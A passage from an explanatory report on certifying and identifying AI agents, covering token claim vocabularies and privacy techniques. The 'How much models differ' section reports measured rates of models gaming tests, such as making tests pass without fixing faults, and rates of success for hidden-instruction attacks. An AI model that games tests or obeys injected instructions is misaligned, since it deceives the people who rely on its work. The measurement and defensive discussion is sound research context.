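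It is hard to decide what should void a certificate because assessments are slow. The Cloud Security Alliance says that one takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, so an operator who edited the prompt weekly would never have a valid certificate if every edit voided it. But if no change voided it, the certificate would soon no longer describe the agent in use. It seems reasonable to require a new assessment for a new model, tool or permission, and to rely on regular retests for smaller changes. Fin, which has a certified customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months if the technical tests are repeated at least every three months.

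Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three other schemes, launched by the British Standards Institution in October 2026, that don't examine an agent's actions. One tests finished applications, such as chatbots and summarisers, for qualities such as correctness and toxicity, and includes the effects of the customer's own data and prompts. Another assesses how well a developer manages one product's risks. The third prepares suppliers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under EU law.

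The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is broader still, because an auditor checks how an organisation manages its AI systems in general. A certificate shows that Quill has procedures for dealing with risks, but not that its purchasing agent resists malicious web pages.

Singapore accredited five testing firms when its programme opened on 14 October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. Each accreditation lasts a year and covers only the testing abilities that the firm has demonstrated. On the same day, the government released a starter kit for testing agents. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that the kit covers how an agent reached its result as well as whether the result was right. Testers look at the tools and information the agent used, the decisions it made, whether it kept to its permissions, and whether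 the safeguards worked.

Accreditations with similar names can cover different things. CREST, a non-profit body for security companies, has two AI accreditations. One, from August, is for firms that test the security of AI systems. The other, covered in Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited*, is for firms that use AI to test other systems. A credential that mentioned only "CREST AI accreditation" would not show which one the tester had.

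### How much models differ

Test results are worth checking only if agents differ in ways that matter to a service. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published evidence that their models do. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker measures, among other things, how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report these results:

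| Model | Cheating rate across 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences could change how much of an agent's work a company decides to check. Suppose a company pays outside agents to fix faults in its software, and each agent has 50 chances a week to make a test pass without fixing anything. At the rates in the table, an agent running Grok 4.7 would cheat about 25 times a week, one running Claude Fable 5.2 about twice, and one running GPT-6.2 Astra less than once. The company might check only a sample of Astra's work, but it would have to check all of Grok's.

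Even low rates of cheating matter for agents that work all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

For Dana's shop, resistance to hidden instructions matters more than honesty about software tests, and the models rank differently on it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single safety score would hide whether a model is prone to cheating or to being tricked.

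Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on hidden instructions, so the partnership doesn't appear to have skewed the results in Nvidia's favor.

Cheating rates from different testers can't be combined, because the testers define cheating differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or working out an answer from information stored near the task. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts actions that go outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent that found the answer in a file it was allowed to open might therefore be cheating under Thaman's definition but not under the institute's. The institute presents its rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that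 reads the agents' logs may miss some cases.

Cheating can distort capability results too. NIST describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they would not have had in the real situation, such as details of the solution. An agent could get a high AgentBench rating the same way. A capability certificate should therefore state whether anyone reviewed the logs for cheating.

### From a tested model to a configured agent

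A shop that knew Dana's agent ran Claude Fable 5.2 could look up the model's results, so the credential wouldn't need to repeat them. Looking them up would also give the shop the latest figures. Those results might not apply to Dana's agent, though.

There is good reason to doubt that they apply exactly. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a June 2025 analysis, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that the amount of cheating-like behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A prompt that tells an agent to finish every task no matter what could plausibly produce more cheating than the tracker recorded, and one that allows it to report failure could produce less.

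Tools also matter, because a model that has no way to edit the test files could cheat by editing them if it had a tool that runs any program.

Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing company Vulcan, makes the same point in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). He says many testers may simply run standard questions or generic attacks against a client's system. He considers this a useful start but not enough, because a proper test has to fit the application, its tools, its data and the threats it faces. Leung has a commercial interest in this view because Vulcan sells such tests, but the evidence on prompts supports it.

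The model's result is still informative. If two agents are otherwise similar but one runs a model that cheats half the time, a customer would be right to inspect that agent's work more carefully. But a credential shouldn't present a model's 0.8% rate as the agent's own. There is more reason to include a test of the configured agent, because the service can't look up that result by the model's name.

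### When bad applicants want the certificate most

A certificate can do harm if the certifier does little checking. Dishonest companies are more likely to apply for an easy certificate because they may need it to attract customers at all, whereas honest companies with good reputations don't need it much.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 agents are hostile. If 10% of the honest agents and 30% of the hostile ones get a certificate, 95 honest and 15 hostile agents are certified. Hostile agents then make up 13.6% of those with a certificate and 3.9% of those without one, so a service would be safer treating the certificate as a warning than as reassurance.

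Something similar happened with privacy seals, which TRUSTe sold for websites to display. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which the economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's certifications with independent safety ratings. He found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. This is stronger evidence than the finding that TRUSTe's seal made no difference to faulty P3P codes, because here the seal was a bad sign.

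The same study also found that sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than others. BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, so the problem was lax certification rather than certification itself.

Accreditation can keep certifiers strict, because an outside body can examine certifiers' methods and refuse those who are careless. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists competence, impartiality and conflict-of-interest requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. Singapore's programme charges testing firms no fee, so the body that runs it doesn't lose income by turning a firm away. But the firms' clients still pay them, and may prefer a tester who finds few problems.

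AIUC-1 is weaker in this respect. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Each vendor chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would have to pay for losses caused by certified agents. This argument is reasonable for insured losses, but it doesn't apply to losses that the policy excludes or to agents whose owners buy the certificate without insurance. A shop that receives a bad order may also be unable to claim on the policy.

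Legal liability can be slow. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, years after customers had relied on its seals. A certifier has more reason to be careful if it expects to be sued quickly by people who can show what it failed to check. The six parts of a certification claim make this easier to show, because they record exactly what the certifier said it had done.

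### Linking to a live record

A certifier that finds a problem also needs a way to withdraw its approval. A certificate copied into a token in January may still look valid in June, even if the agent failed its retest in April. If the token links to the certificate instead, the service can check its current status.

The Entity Attestation Token, a format for signed claims about devices and software, provides a precedent. The IETF published it as RFC 9711 in April 2025. The token's `dloas` claim is for digital letters of approval, which describe a certification that a device or application has received. The claim contains the address of a registrar that stores the letters, a label for the certified platform and, if the certification is for an application, a label for that too. The recipient uses these to fetch the letter itself.

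Two features of this design suit agents well. First, it labels the platform and the application separately, which makes it harder to present a certificate for one as a certificate for the other. An agent credential could likewise distinguish the model from the configured agent. Second, the party that checked the device's evidence normally makes the claim, rather than the device itself, and that party may include it only if the device has the certification.

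Public registers for agents are beginning to appear. Since June 2026, companies with AIUC-1 certification have been able to add its mark to their entries in the free public register of cloud and AI providers run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). But a company's entry doesn't establish whether the certificate covers the agent asking for access. For that, the record would have to include the agent's configuration hash and the date of its latest retest, and the service would have to compare the hash with the one in the agent's token.

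This is too much trouble for an order worth at most $400, so Dana's shop can leave certificates out of its decision. A company about to give its trade secrets to another firm's agent should ask for a certificate. It should fetch the record before the negotiation begins and withhold the secrets if the record is missing, out of date or for a different configuration.

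## Agreeing on the names and meanings of claims

For each fact the platform decides to state about Dana's agent, it has to choose a name, a data type and a set of allowed values, and the shop's software has to use the same ones. A person who saw `agent_version: 4.2` could ask whether it referred to the model or to the program around it, but the shop's server applies whatever rule its programmer wrote for that name, or skips the claim if there is no rule.

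So far, each specification has defined claims in its own way. *Agent Credentials*, a proposal within an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes claims that vary in format, in structure and in how they identify the agent. Every issuer and verifier therefore has to build custom connections to the others.

### How KYA-OS works

Most of the vocabularies discussed so far extend OAuth or OpenID Connect. Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS), which is a protocol, not an operating system, has different origins and its own names for many of the same things. The identity verification company Vouched donated the protocol, then called MCP-I, to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).

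An agent uses it in three steps:

1. The agent generates a private and a public key and gets a decentralized identifier (DID). One kind, `did:key`, is an encoded form of the public key itself. Another, `did:web`, points to a domain where the operator publishes the current key.
2. A person approves the agent's request on a consent page. The agent then receives a signed delegation, which contains its DID, its permissions, an expiry time and any constraints.
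3. For each request, the agent signs a proof that refers to the delegation and typically lasts five minutes. The service checks the proof, the delegation and whether the permission covers the request.

Identity alone does not authorize an agent to do anything. Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* explains that a service can refuse every request from an agent that has a valid DID and a good reputation but no delegation.

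Vouched's own service doesn't yet do everything the protocol describes. The protocol lets an agent pass part of its authority to another, but Vouched checks only the last delegation in the chain. Under the protocol, only the agent may hold its private key, but Vouched keeps the keys of the agents it hosts. Vouched documents both gaps. They matter to a shop because a credential with all the right KYA-OS names doesn't show which checks took place.

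### The same facts in five vocabularies

The table compares how five vocabularies record similar facts. The KYA-OS column uses the field names from Vouched's *Managing Delegations*. A dash means the vocabulary has no specific claim for the fact.

| Fact | Nagabhushanaradhya | McGuinness | Sharif | Microsoft Entra | KYA-OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent | `agent_instance_id` | `agent_instance_id`, copied into `act.sub` or `sub` | `agent_id` | `azp` or `appid` | `agent_did` |
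| Model | `agent_model`, a string | `agent_model`, an object | – | – | – |
| Model version | `agent_version` | `version`, inside `agent_model` | – | – | – |
| Organisation | `agent_provider` | – | `agent_owner`, which may also be a person | `tid`, the customer's section of the directory | – |
| Whom the agent acts for | `delegator_sub` | `sub` | `sub` | `oid` | `user_did` |
| Permissions | `scope` | `scope` | `agent_capabilities` | `scp` or `roles` | `scopes` |
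| Limits | `delegation_constraints` | – | `agent_spend_limit` | – | `constraints` |
| Trust | `agent_trust_level`, any text | – | `agent_trust_level`, from L0 to L4 | – | – |

No fact has the same name in all five columns. Different names are a nuisance, but programmers notice them. A shared name with two definitions is more dangerous because software can appear to work until the definitions lead to different decisions.

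Two proposals define `agent_model` as different types. In Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal, it is a string such as `M-4.2`. In McGuinness's draft, it is an object that must contain an `id` and may contain a `version`, and an authorization server must reject evidence that lacks the `id`. McGuinness's sample access tokens also put the object inside `act`, so a shop that looks for the model at the top level of the token would not find it.

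The same problem affects the settings that a server publishes about itself. Nagabhushanaradhya defines `agent_claims_supported` as a list of claims, but in Sharif's draft its value is `true`. A program that expects a list could crash when it receives `true`.

Other claims clash in meaning. Nagabhushanaradhya's `agent_version` gives the version of the model, although the name suggests the version of the agent's software. Suppose Dana's agent runs M-4.2 inside version 7 of Quill's program, and version 6 of that program had a security hole. A shop that required an `agent_version` of at least 7 would turn her agent away, even though Quill has fixed the hole.

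`delegator_sub` and `sub` also differ when a second agent is involved. If Dana's agent gives the price comparison to another agent, the second agent's `delegator_sub` is Dana's agent, the party that most recently passed on authority. Under McGuinness's rules, `sub` is still Dana. `agent_capabilities` means abilities in one proposal and permissions in another.

Newer drafts add definitions. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (September 2026) defines a scope as the set of capabilities that one step in a delegation chain grants, whereas Sharif treats scopes and capabilities as separate. The same draft defines a constraint as a condition the agent must meet before a service will act. In KYA-OS, constraints limit where, when and how often an agent can use its delegation, for example by capping it at 100 calls. IETF's *AIP* (April 2026) divides the information among a Credential Token, a Principal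 Token and a Capability Manifest.

The trust scales don't match either. Nagabhushanaradhya allows any text in `agent_trust_level`, such as `medium` or `gold`, while Sharif allows only L0 to L4. KYA-OS's three levels describe how much of the protocol an organisation has implemented, and Ganesan's AL0 to AL3 describe how well the hardware protects a key. A log entry containing only "level 3" could therefore refer to the agent's login, its hardware or the service's software.

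An identifier that one scheme accepts can be too unstable for another. KYA-OS allows both `did:key` and `did:web`, but a `did:key` changes whenever the agent's key does, so McGuinness's rules exclude it as an `agent_instance_id`. A platform could use a `did:web` instead if it gave each running agent its own.

Two products from the same company can treat a field differently even when its name, type and value are identical. Suppose a delegation from Vouched lists `https://shop.example` under `allowed_origins`, the websites from which an agent may use the delegation. Vouched's plug-in for web servers would also accept a request from `https://orders.shop.example`, but its online verification service would refuse that request because it compares addresses exactly.

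### One token at two servers

Suppose the platform takes its trust level from Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal and its spending limit from Sharif's draft. It issues this token for Dana's agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.platform.example",
  "sub": "dana@office.example",
  "aud": "orders.shop.example",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796126700,
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "agent_id": "agent-58c1",
  "agent_owner": "dana@office.example",
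  "agent_model": "M-4.2",
  "agent_trust_level": "medium",
  "agent_spend_limit": 40000
}
```

The shop is replacing its order server and runs the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks. The old server supports OAuth but no claims about agents. The new one follows Sharif's draft and treats amounts as US cents.

| Claim | Old server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| `scope` | Allows the agent to create orders | Allows the agent to create orders |
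| `agent_model` | Ignores it | Ignores it, because Sharif doesn't define it |
| `agent_spend_limit` | Ignores it | Would limit each order to $400 |
| `agent_trust_level` | Ignores it | Rejects the whole token, because `medium` isn't on Sharif's list |

The old server would accept an order for $3,000, which Dana's limit was supposed to prevent. The new server would refuse an order for $250, which she wants.

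Both servers follow their rules. As Sharif notes, OpenID Connect requires a recipient to ignore claims that it doesn't understand. An issuer can therefore add a claim without breaking services that don't support it. But a server that implements Sharif's claims must check their types and values, and reject the token if any are wrong.

The refusal is annoying, but somebody will notice it and correct the trust level. The missing limit is worse, because nothing appears to go wrong until the agent spends too much.

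A server can safely ignore a claim that grants a permission, because the agent can then do less than Dana intended, but ignoring a restriction lets the agent do more. So a server can safely ignore `agent_capabilities` if it is Nagabhushanaradhya's description of the agent's abilities, but not if it is Sharif's list of the most the agent may do.

Under McGuinness's draft, recipients also ignore unknown parts of an object inside a claim unless another specification defines them. If a platform added `"compressed": true` to `agent_model` to disclose that it was running a compressed copy, most services would treat the agent as if it ran the full model.

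Checking for support in advance helps only partly. McGuinness tells platforms to confirm that an authorization server supports his claims before relying on them, and Sharif has a similar setting for identity providers. Both settings describe the server that issues the token, but the shop has to enforce the limit. JSON Web Tokens also have a `crit` header that lists extensions a recipient must understand or else reject the token, but it covers parts of the header, not claims.

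A better solution is to make the permission depend on the limit. The structured authorization details described earlier do this at the authorization server, which must reject any type it doesn't recognise. For the shop's two servers, a new scope such as `orders.create_limited` would be enough, provided the platform sends it instead of `orders.create`. The old server would refuse the order because it wouldn't recognise the new scope, while the new server would look for the limit.

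### The cost of translating between vocabularies

A shop could instead accept several vocabularies and translate them. If eight are in use, making every credential work everywhere requires a mapping from each vocabulary into each of the other seven, or 8 × 7 = 56 one-way mappings. Translating through a common vocabulary requires only one mapping into it and one out of it for each of the eight, or 16 in all.

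Translating directly between every pair of *n* vocabularies, in both directions, requires *n*(*n* − 1) mappings. Translating through a common vocabulary requires 2*n*, which is fewer when *n* is greater than three. The gap widens with each added vocabulary. For example, a ninth would need 16 new mappings without a common vocabulary and two with it.

Someone also has to maintain the mappings. When one of the eight vocabularies changes, its users must check 14 direct mappings, or two if there is a common vocabulary. Claim names can change even within one company. Entra's older tokens identify the agent in `appid` and its newer ones in `azp`, so a service that accepts both needs a small translation table.

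No single shop has to write all 56 mappings. A shop that uses Sharif's claims internally needs seven, one into Sharif's from each of the other vocabularies, or fewer if its customers don't use them all. The total is still a fair measure of how much work the industry duplicates.

Translating claims through a common vocabulary can lose information. For example, KYA-OS can limit a delegation to 100 calls. If another vocabulary had the same limit but the common one had no field for it, the translation would drop the limit even though both systems support it.

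No mapping can recover a fact that the issuer never recorded. Suppose a gateway converts one of Nagabhushanaradhya's tokens into Sharif's format, which requires `agent_owner`. The original token has `agent_provider: Larch`, a vague claim that doesn't show whether Larch controls the agent. Larch trained the model but doesn't control the agent, so if the gateway copies the name into `agent_owner`, the new claim will be false.

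Trust levels are similar. A gateway might translate `medium` as L2 because L2 is in the middle of Sharif's scale. But L2 also means that the agent proved its identity with a certificate or a signed token. The original issuer never claimed this, and the gateway has no evidence for it. If the gateway signs the new token, a shop that trusts the gateway may believe the claim.

Model names can be hard to convert from one format to another. Nagabhushanaradhya gives `claude-3-opus` as an example of an `agent_model` value. To convert this into McGuinness's object, a program has to put the 3 in either the `id` or the `version`. A rule written for that name might split another developer's model names in the wrong place.

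A gateway should therefore leave out any claim it can't establish. If the missing claim is required, or is a restriction the new format can't express, the gateway should refuse the token. It should also keep the original token, so an investigator can compare what the issuer signed with what the shop received.

### Ways to agree

The least disruptive remedy is to reuse OAuth's existing claims. Pieter Kasselman argued for this at a working group meeting on 3 June. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records his objection to a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols when agents are software and much of what they need already exists. Reuse is particularly good for permissions and limits, because services already have code that enforces `scope`.

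But OAuth has no established claim for the model an agent runs, and drafts disagree about which existing claim should identify the agent. McGuinness uses `sub`, `act`, `scope` and `cnf` where they fit, and adds new claims for facts that existing OAuth claims don't cover.

New claims can go into a public registry. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the list of claim names for JSON Web Tokens. McGuinness's draft asks it to add four names and Sharif's asks for ten:

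- McGuinness requests `agent_instance_id`, `agent_platform`, `agent_model` and `agent_runtime`.
- Sharif's ten include `agent_id`, `agent_owner`, `agent_capabilities` and `agent_spend_limit`.

The two lists have no name in common, so IANA could accept both. A platform would then have two registered claims for identifying the agent, `agent_id` and `agent_instance_id`. A registry can stop two specifications from using the same name differently, but it doesn't prevent duplicate claims like these.

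The requests also have no field for a claim's type, only for its name, a short description, the body that controls changes and a reference to the specification. A programmer who looked up `agent_model` in the registry would have to open McGuinness's specification to learn that it isn't a string.

Prefixes keep names from clashing, and no one has to approve them. Microsoft's agent claims begin with `xms_`, and Nagabhushanaradhya recommends that custom agent types have the form `vendor:type`, as in `acme:financial_advisor`. A full web address, such as `https://shop.example/claims/max_boxes`, is even safer because only one party controls the domain at any time.

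A prefix prevents clashes only if nobody else chooses it. Sharif starts every claim with `agent_` to avoid clashes with existing OpenID Connect claims, but Nagabhushanaradhya and McGuinness use the same prefix, so it doesn't prevent clashes among the three proposals. If eight companies instead each invent a claim for the model under their own unique prefix, no two claims clash, but everybody still has to write mappings between them.

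A shared schema sets the types of data in a message. It is a file that lists the message's fields and the values each may have, and software can use it to check messages automatically. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Protocol Schemas* has eight schemas for KYA-OS, including one for delegations and one for audit records. Each stays unchanged at a fixed web address, and any revision gets a new address, so a shop can keep using the version it has tested.

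A schema would catch a string where the shop expects an object, or `medium` where it expects L0 to L4, but it is much less help with meaning. Both definitions of `agent_capabilities` describe a list of strings, so the same list could be valid under either. A schema also would not have shown that Vouched's two verifiers match website addresses differently.

Test cases would reveal differences in meaning that affect a decision. For example, a specification could include a delegation for `https://shop.example`, a request from `https://orders.shop.example`, and the answer every verifier must give. Test cases take longer to write than a schema, but they are the best of these remedies for such differences.

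The last option is a profile for one industry, which fills in the details that a general specification leaves open. A payments profile could require a currency code with every spending limit and state whether the limit includes tax. Banks and card companies could agree on this without waiting for other industries, such as hospitals, to agree on theirs. AP2 comes close to such a profile, because anyone who adds a type of constraint has to specify exactly how to evaluate it.

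Profiles can become detailed. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's working group for travel has published one for travellers' needs that covers food preferences and allergies for more than 1,000 ingredients and cuisines, according to *DIF Newsletter #62* (2026). It describes the traveller, not the agent, but no general standard for agents would go into that much detail. Separate profiles make more work for agents that operate across industries. An agent that books a flight, orders paper and files an expense claim might have to support three.

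A platform can combine these options. Existing OAuth claims suit permissions and limits, and registered names suit a few widely used facts. Experimental claims should be named under a web address until other issuers want to use them.

### Whether to register names now

McGuinness argues for registering general names for agent claims early, because companies across the industry are inventing their own and he wants them to settle on one vocabulary "before divergence hardens". He keeps his definitions minimal so that other specifications can add detail, and says the names are open to change during review.

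The argument is strongest where products are already in use. Once thousands of services have code for Entra's `xms_act_fct`, Microsoft has little reason to replace it, and any later standard will have to coexist with it. Companies will also keep inventing claims without a common reference until a standard exists.

McGuinness does not register a claim for assurance tiers because doing so too early "would freeze the wrong thing". The same argument for waiting could apply to `agent_model`, whose definition assumes that an agent has one primary model. If most agents come to choose among ten models for each step, a registered claim for the primary one might be accurate but nearly useless, and services would already have built rules on it.

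Grace Rachmany, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's executive director, says in the foundation's June newsletter that international standards bodies customarily require at least two unrelated implementations before they consider an idea ready. She adds that this test has become less reliable because some companies are now large enough to set a standard by themselves. A stricter test would be better for a claim, requiring two unrelated issuers to produce it and two unrelated services to make the same decision when they receive it.

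Some claims in the five vocabularies seem much closer to ready for registration than others. Nagabhushanaradhya and McGuinness both use `agent_instance_id`, with a string value, for one running agent, which is a good reason to register it soon. They also agree that a service may need the model's name, so `agent_model` could follow once somebody settles its type.

`agent_capabilities` should be left unregistered for now or, preferably, replaced with two clearer names, because registering either definition would make tokens that follow the other misleading. `agent_trust_level` should also be left unregistered, at least until the two proposals that include it use the same scale.

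### Where the work stands at the end of 2026

By 9 September, the IETF working group's draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, but the new document is unlikely to settle the list of claims. Their last version, from July, was meant to be informational, and they deliberately applied existing standards without defining a new protocol.

The June meeting showed that much is still undecided. Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take on the work but said the draft felt like a shopping list of standards. He asked whether the workload identity standards alone could cover the necessary cases, or whether some cases would always need OAuth. Paul Carleton reported that the question of how agents should authenticate came up in every conversation with large companies about the Model Context Protocol, and he asked for specific examples of delegation. The chairs wanted the group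 to finish older documents first.

The drafts that do define claims have less backing. McGuinness's and Sharif's are both individual submissions, which expire in January and February 2027 unless renewed. Anyone can post such a draft, so its presence on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF has agreed to it.

Sharif thanks members of the OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity management for reviewing his claims, but his draft isn't a foundation standard. Neither is Nagabhushanaradhya's, despite its title. The foundation's finished work on `verified_claims` is more useful for now because it gives issuers a standard way to record how they checked a claim, whatever the claim is called.

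The Decentralized Identity Foundation has moved faster. Vouched and the foundation released version 1.0.0 of KYA-OS in summer 2026. Vouched reported nearly 10,000 visitors to the protocol's online resources in the four months after the donation, though this measures interest rather than use. The foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (August 2026) mentions plans for version 1.2 later in the year. It also reports that a separate task force is evaluating languages for delegated authority, so the foundation hasn't settled on one way to express permissions.

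Work on payments involves fewer parties. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, credits Verifiable Intent to both Mastercard and Google, so at least two large companies share a vocabulary for payments. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has decided to set up a focus group on AI agents, identity and security that anyone can join. The group is welcome, but it could produce another vocabulary.

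NIST may have the best evidence of which claims people want. In its February concept paper, it asked what metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and the paper drew more than 600 responses. Counting how many unrelated organisations requested each claim, and how often they meant the same thing by it, would be a better guide to which names are ready than any single draft.

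## Assembling a credential and limiting what each verifier sees

If all credentials used the same claim names, any service could read any agent's credential. Services could also compare what they read more easily, so even a true claim could harm the person behind the agent or the company that runs it.

### The cost of saying too much

Suppose Sarah, the traveller in Indicio's hypothetical case, asks her household assistant to plan a holiday, and the assistant shows the same identifier to a hotel and an airline. If the two companies share their logs, the airline can see that this agent has booked a room in Lisbon from 3 to 10 May and raise the fare for those dates. Biometric Update reports that Indicio wants to prevent this kind of personalised pricing. McGuinness likewise advises platforms not to let an agent's identifier become a lasting pseudonym for its user across parts of life that the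 user would rather keep separate.

Even without an identifier, the other claims in a credential can narrow down which assistant presented it. Suppose a million assistants run 20 model versions on 50 versions of platform software in 100 regions. That makes 100,000 combinations, so on average only ten assistants share each one. A configuration hash reveals even more. If the prompt for Sarah's assistant contains her name, its hash is probably unique.

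Claims about the model and platform also reveal an operator's suppliers, and a verifier that recognizes a well-known brand can refuse the agent before it has done anything. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

### The airlines' policies in November 2026

United's ban, announced on 11 November, is among the broadest so far. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that automated agents need United's written permission to use its website or app. Unauthorised agents may not make or change bookings, even under the customer's supervision, and United says it will cancel such bookings without notice. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies.

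Reports differ on whether Sarah's assistant could still watch fares. *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) states that agents may browse United's site and compare prices. Travel Noire's account of the terms suggests that agents need permission even for that.

Other airlines are more open. Delta lets suitably authenticated agents make certain bookings through customers' accounts. American allows some AI tools to help with purchases but monitors automated traffic and blocks it when necessary. Southwest lets customers search for flights in ChatGPT and then pay on its own website.

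A credential could meet some of United's objections:

- **Shared passwords.** United warns that giving an agent a login can expose sensitive information. If the airline issued the agent a key-bound token, the agent wouldn't need the password.
- **Unintended purchases.** A permission could limit what the agent may buy, and an agent identifier would let the airline cut off one agent that misbehaves.
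- **The cost of searches.** An analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* thinks United also wants to avoid paying for a surge of automated flight searches. With an operator identifier, it could cap each operator's searches.

Two other objections are harder to meet. At check-in, passengers must confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items. An agent's claim that Sarah has confirmed this rests only on the platform's word, so the airline should ask her directly. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said, "I don't want to create another middleman," and no claim in a credential can resolve that objection.

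An airline that wanted to refuse only bad agents could therefore ask for a key, a permission, an agent identifier and an operator identifier. It wouldn't need to know the model or a trust score. But it would probably learn the operator's brand when the operator registered, and a credential can't stop it from favouring some brands over others.

A general ban also gives agents a reason to hide. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, says in Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that his airline can identify agents when they arrive. Loosemore warns about agents in the customer's own browser, which Delta may not be able to identify, so bans may mostly catch agents that identify themselves honestly.

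It is too early to tell which policy works better. United and Delta both report few agents so far. Agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

### Separate tokens and selective release

The simplest way to limit disclosure is to give each service its own token. Sarah's assistant might be `agent-3f2a` at the airline and `agent-b90c` at the hotel. It also needs a different key for each, because a reused public key would identify it as easily as a reused name.

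When an agent causes harm, someone must still be able to find the person behind it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which services see a pseudonym and the link to the agent's owner stays in escrow. The paper acknowledges that this moves the privacy risk elsewhere, but argues that it lets auditors check how anyone compels the release of an owner's identity.

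An authorization server can also hold back claims that a service has no rule for. In McGuinness's project tracker example, the server passes on the agent's model because the tracker has a rule about model versions, but it holds back the agent's platform software.

The drawback is that the server itself sees everything. Biometric Update reports that Indicio's speakers made a similar objection to central lists of agents. The company that runs such a list sees every booking and can charge for every check, and if its system fails, the agents that depend on it stop working.

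### Revealing one claim from a signed credential

With selective disclosure, the holder decides which claims to show. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) explains the IETF's format for this, SD-JWT, in which the issuer signs a hash of each claim instead of the claim itself. Suppose Sarah has a credential with five claims, and a hotel needs to know only that she is over 18:

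1. The issuer combines each claim with a random value, called a salt, and computes the hash. It signs a token that contains the five hashes, and gives Sarah the token, the claims and the salts.
2. Sarah's wallet sends the hotel the token and one line, such as `["x7Qp...", "age_over_18", true]`.
3. The hotel hashes the line and checks that the result is among the five signed hashes.

The salt stops the hotel from guessing the other claims. Without it, the hotel could hash all 36,500 or so dates of birth in a century and see which one matched. The hotel can still count the hashes, so it learns that Sarah has four other claims, unless the issuer has added dummy hashes.

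SD-JWT doesn't prevent tracking by itself, because the signature and hashes are the same at every visit. The EU's digital identity wallet, which every member state must offer by the end of 2026, therefore receives each credential as a batch of single-use copies, each with its own key. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) examines a weakness of this approach, credential pooling, in which people combine their credentials to pass as one person. Fresh keys make pooling harder to detect, since a service can't easily tell whether two credentials belong to the same holder.

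Another option is a BBS+ signature, from which the holder derives a new proof for each use. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses it to let an agent prove facts about its certified tools without showing the whole list. A proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds to make and 13.8 to check, compared with about 0.1 to check an ordinary signature. The delay is small for a hotel booking, but it adds up for a service that handles thousands of requests a second.

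None of this helps if every service demands every claim. The EU plans to register services along with the information they may ask for, and *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) notes that the wallet would reject any request for more than that. Agents' wallets could apply the same rule.

### Proving that a limit is high enough

A zero-knowledge proof can keep a spending limit private. Suppose Sarah has told her agent to spend at most $1,500 on a trip, and a travel seller asks for $1,180. The seller needs to know that the agent can pay $1,180, but not what its limit is.

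The method begins with a commitment, a number that fixes the limit but hides it:

*C* = *LG* + *rH*

*L* is the limit, *r* is a random secret, and *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve. Sarah's wallet signs *C*, and the agent shows it to the seller. The seller subtracts the price, *p*, times *G*:

*C* − *pG* = (*L* − *p*)*G* + *rH*

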